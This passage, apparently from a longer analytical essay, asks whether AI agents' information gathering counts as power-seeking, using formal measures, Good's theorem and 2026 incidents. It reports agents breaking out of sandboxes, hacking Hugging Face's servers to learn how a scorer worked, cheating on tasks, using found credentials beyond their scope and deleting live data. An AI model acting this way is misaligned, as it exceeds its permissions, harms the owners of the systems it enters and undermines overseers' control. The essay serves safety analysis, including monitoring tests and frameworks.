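Here I is the number of bits that the readings reveal about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that can't perceive any effect of its actions has zero empowerment, so empowerment depends on the ability to sense. Suppose the agent with the boxes senses only which thing it gets. Before it reads the labels, opening a different box doesn't change the odds of getting each thing. Afterwards, it can produce any of four readings at will. However, Salge and colleagues mostly calculate empowerment from the actual state of the world.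 In any actual arrangement, each box reliably yields a different thing, so the labels again make no difference.

Empowerment also gives an odd result for read-only agents. An agent that can choose which of 1,024 different files to read has complete control over its own sensor readings, so it has 10 bits of empowerment even if it can't affect anything else. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) distinguishes between the channel from a controller to the future state of a system and the channel from a sensor to the controller. Reading widens the channel from the sensor, but the system is affected only if the agent or somebody else acts.

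Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of how well a person can attain goals. If C(g) is the chance that the person would attain goal g by pursuing it, this measure is

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ is at least 1, and a higher value gives more weight to reliable success. Their model also assumes that everyone can see the full state, but it takes the person's behaviour as given and doesn't assume that it is the best possible, so a person who has to guess gets a lower result. In simulations of random environments, their measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about as often as a coin flip.

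| Measure | Labels unread, one opening | Labels read, one opening | No openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' average, with the full state known | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same average, calculated from the agent's beliefs | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tarsney's set of lotteries | One | Every lottery over the four things | One (it gets nothing) |
| Empowerment, from the actual arrangement | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
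| Empowerment, from the agent's beliefs | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, with ζ = 2 | −2 | 2 | −∞ |

The measures based on what the agent knows all rise when it reads the labels. They are the better guide for a company deciding what an agent may read, because a real agent has to act on what it knows.

### When knowing more hurts

The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average. If o is something the agent might observe and a is an action, then

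Σ P(o) × max over a of E[u | a, o] ≥ max over a of Σ P(o) × E[u | a, o].

On the left side, the agent observes o and then picks the best action for it, while on the right it picks a single action to use in every case. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent can always ignore what it has observed. In the boxes example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/4.

An agent usually has to give something up to get information, though. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected reward from gathering it minus the expected reward from the best alternative. By this definition, the value of reading the labels is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, so an agent should not give up more than that much reward to read them.

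Good's theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns, so it can fail in games. Suppose the boxes have an owner, who earns 0.4 for letting the agent open one but loses 1 if the agent takes the thing it wants. If the agent has to guess, the owner expects to gain 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and agrees. If the owner knows that the agent has read the labels, she expects to lose 0.6 and refuses, so reading cuts the agent's chance of success from 1/4 to zero.

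The agent would do best by reading the labels in secret. But an owner who can't check will expect it to do that, and will refuse anyway. The agent may therefore be better off if it can prove that it had no way to read them. Similarly, a company that can verify what an agent hasn't seen might let it do more.

Something similar happened in July 2026 among the agents taking OpenAI's hacking test. METR found that the agents believed the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had seen the answer to its task in an unapproved way. They called such agents "poisoned", and some took steps to stop newcomers from seeing the answer. The scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, but the agents' caution made sense given what they believed.

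Wanting to know something also differs from wanting to change it. Tom Everitt and colleagues made this distinction precise in a 2021 paper, *Agent Incentives*, using diagrams with points for the agent's decision, its reward and facts about the world. Arrows show what causes what and what the agent can observe. A fact has value of information if the agent could get more reward by observing it before deciding. The agent has an incentive to control a fact only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that fact to its reward. In the box example, the agent has good reason to learn the arrangement because it affects the reward, but can't gain by changing the arrangement because the agent's decision doesn't affect it.

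That changes if somebody has covered the labels. What the agent sees now depends on whether it removes the cover, and its reward depends on what it sees, so a path runs from its decision through the cover to its reward. An agent whose only goal is to learn something therefore has an incentive to control whatever determines whether it finds out, such as a permission setting or a person who could tell it.

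### The argument, premise by premise

The case for including information in accounts of power-seeking has four premises:

1. Information raises what an agent can attain for many different goals.
2. Agents with many different goals therefore often have reason to seek it.
3. Some agents seek more than their task needs.
4. Seeking that extra information can lead to harmful control.

Good's theorem supports the claim that information helps an agent achieve more, as long as the agent can act on it and nobody reacts badly. But some facts serve many more goals than others. The label on a box helps only agents that want something from the boxes. An administrator's password, like money, helps with almost any goal that involves the company's computers. Knowing which activity the company monitors is similarly useful. The minutes of an old meeting may help with hardly any goals. The premise that information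 is useful for most goals is therefore strongest for credentials and knowledge of a system's defences, and weak for most of what an agent reads in a day.

Having a reason to seek information doesn't mean that an agent will seek it. Tarsney's proofs concern an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are, in effect, drawn at random, whereas companies train language models towards particular behaviour. Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the theory often makes no prediction. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

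The philosophers David Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow are more sceptical. Thorstad argues that the formal theorems about power-seeking don't show what people think they show. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. He also objects that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that the proofs still establish something worth knowing, that agents will make sacrifices and take risks for power, as in the 75% gamble on the labels.

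Some agents will also gather too little information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* explains that gathering information delays the reward for finishing a task, so planning software with limited time often neglects it.

Most of the evidence that some agents seek more than their task needs comes from cases where the agents were struggling. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack. During the run, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and probed the limits of their tools. Most of this was reconnaissance, and the training reinforced it. METR found that one agent in the attack itself had obtained credentials for a cloud service. The agent reasoned that the message board didn't prohibit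 using the credentials elsewhere, so it was free to check what they gave access to.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This category is broader than excessive reading, but the incidents suggest that the July agents were not the only ones to exceed their tasks.

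The July attack is also the best evidence that seeking information can lead to harmful control. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could produce the answer to any task in the test. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked. According to METR, this search was a more important motive for attacking Hugging Face than stealing solutions. The agents hoped to find records of other runs there that would show how the scorer was built, so they took over another company's machines largely to read something. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

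There is strong evidence that seeking information *can* lead to harmful control, but one attack shows little about how often it does.

### Is the label too broad?

Every competent agent gathers information. A programmer reads the documentation before changing a program, and a doctor orders tests before choosing a treatment. If all information gathering counts as power-seeking, the term covers most good work and no longer distinguishes worrying behavior from ordinary behavior.

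Reading outside the task would also make a poor alarm. Suppose one agent run in 100 is heading for serious harm, and 90% of these runs and 10% of the harmless ones include some reading outside the task. Only about 8% of the runs that set off the alarm would be heading for serious harm, and people would soon stop checking them.

The objection rules out treating all information gathering as power-seeking, but some of it can still count, because power-seeking means gaining or keeping power beyond what the designers or users intended. An agent that reads the files its task requires becomes more powerful, but the user intended that, so the reading isn't power-seeking.

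### Agents that were only doing their tasks

Another objection is that the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to do what people had told them to do. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercises it had set or tried to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. It attributes what went wrong to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. OpenAI calls cheating on assigned tasks a primary driver of the attack on Hugging Face. If power-seeking means wanting power for its own sake, none of these agents was seeking power.

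The agents that Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about would not seek power for its own sake either. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer wants power only as a way to make more paperclips. Claude Mythos 5 also sought access and resources as a means to an end in the exercise that led it to publish a malicious package. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address for the account and a phone number for the email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Every step served the assigned exercise, and each would have given the model access or resources that nobody had meant it to have. An agent that enters people's systems to get their passwords puts them in the same danger whether it wants the passwords for a test or for an ambition of its own.

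Some evidence also suggests that the July agents went beyond their tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that the agents did many things for broad "instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific account of how these would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get themselves better internet access because it might be useful to the group. Cotra sees a much stronger drive to increase capabilities, knowledge and freedom of action in these agents than in earlier cases of cheating. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about what would help with their own tasks and pursued "access, information, credentials" that might help the collective.

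Cotra's reading relies heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which can be a poor guide to why a model acts. Some of the behaviour may also have been a habit from training. Cotra thinks OpenAI's training may have directly rewarded agents for using the package server as a message board, and an agent that looks for one out of habit isn't calculating that it needs more power. Cotra replies that training could not have directly reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. Some agents also refused to join in, including one that reasoned that the others were clearly hacking infrastructure and that it should not take part.

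Cotra's interpretation fits many of the July agents well, but not all. It fits Anthropic's incidents less well, since each run involved a single agent working on its exercise. Those incidents still involved task-driven power-seeking, because the models tried to finish an exercise by gaining access that nobody meant to give them.

### Blaming the access controls

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as it intended. One could conclude that they were security failures and that the concept of power-seeking adds nothing, because an agent with no security gaps to exploit can't take anything, regardless of its goals.

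Better isolation is probably the quickest way to prevent a repeat, but poor access control explains only how the agents could get in, not why they tried. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and agents still got through by combining unknown flaws. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. Cotra mentions an impossible biology task in which an agent lacked a tool it needed and broke out of its containment to cheat. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure one of several layers and says that Claude should behave well when the others fail.

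The objection has another weakness when applied to read access, because a company often has to grant an agent more access than its task needs, as with the reviewing agent's shared folder, and rely on the agent not to misuse the rest.

### Three ways to draw the line

If only some information gathering is power-seeking, a company needs a way to recognize it. One test is whether the agent read more than its task needed, because the extra reading increases what it could do for other goals without helping with its own. Suppose an agent's task is to fetch one particular thing, and the first label it reads shows where that thing is. Reading the other labels can't improve its chance of success, which is already 1, but it raises its average chance of success over all four goals from 1/2 to 1.

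Nobody can calculate such an average outside a toy case. Hindsight can also mislead, because the agent would have been right to read another label if the first had shown something else. A company could reasonably ask what the agent had grounds to expect from a file before opening it.

Another test is whether the agent saves what it learned somewhere that outlasts its task. A coding agent might copy a password into its notes, for example. OpenAI's agents left a signing key in a cache, where later agents found it. It is easier to check what an agent saved than why it read something. But agents often save notes as a memory aid, and an agent can use a credential within minutes of finding it, without saving it anywhere.

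The clearest sign is an agent using information outside the scope of its task, such as trying a password on a system that the task doesn't involve. This sign also appears last, so it may leave little time to intervene. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the company's live data once it used the token it had found.

| Test | Harm that it can miss | Harmless behaviour that it can flag |
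|---|---|---|
| Reading more than the task needs | Misuse of a file that the agent had good reason to open | Thorough work and unlucky searches |
| Keeping information after the task | Use during the same run | Ordinary notes |
| Using information outside the task's scope | Anything before the first use; influence through people who read the agent's report | A sensible action that the user forgot to mention |

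The tests work better together. In the alarm example, suppose that half of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones include both excess reading and a saved credential. About a third of the runs that meet both conditions would then be harmful, up from 8%. That seems high enough to justify stopping the agent and asking someone to review the run.

The type of information also matters. Reading thirty irrelevant design notes wastes some time, but an agent that searches for administrators' passwords while fixing a date format is seeking the ability to do many things that nobody assigned to it. It is reasonable to call this power-seeking even if the agent never uses the passwords. Accidentally reading a password in a file that the task required is not power-seeking.

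### Safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions mostly treated information gathering as part of some other danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked hacking ability, which includes reconnaissance, and listed undermining safeguards as a subject for further research. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set its main thresholds for help with weapons and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework came closest to treating information gathering as a danger in itself, because its warning levels for deceptive models depended partly on situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in. OpenClaw showed some of this ability when it inferred who was testing it and why.

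The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess risks from the most advanced models, including loss of control. It mentions power-seeking as one possible source of that risk, and lists a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment among the capabilities to consider. Neither the code nor the three companies' frameworks limit how much an agent may read or keep while doing a task.

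The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies broader categories to the July attack. Using a list of indicators for loss of control, it classes the agent's access to the internet and to Hugging Face's servers as unauthorized resource acquisition. Under this classification, access is itself a resource that an agent can wrongly acquire, even before using it to change anything.

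The companies' responses to the incidents deal with information more directly than their frameworks did. Anthropic now tests models before release on a hacking exercise that has no solution within its permitted scope, to see whether they look for one outside that scope. OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

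OpenAI is also training models to stay within their original task and permissions even after they find exposed credentials. The task limit matters for read-only agents. The software company's reviewing agent has permission to open the salary files, so only a rule about its task would give it a reason to leave them alone.
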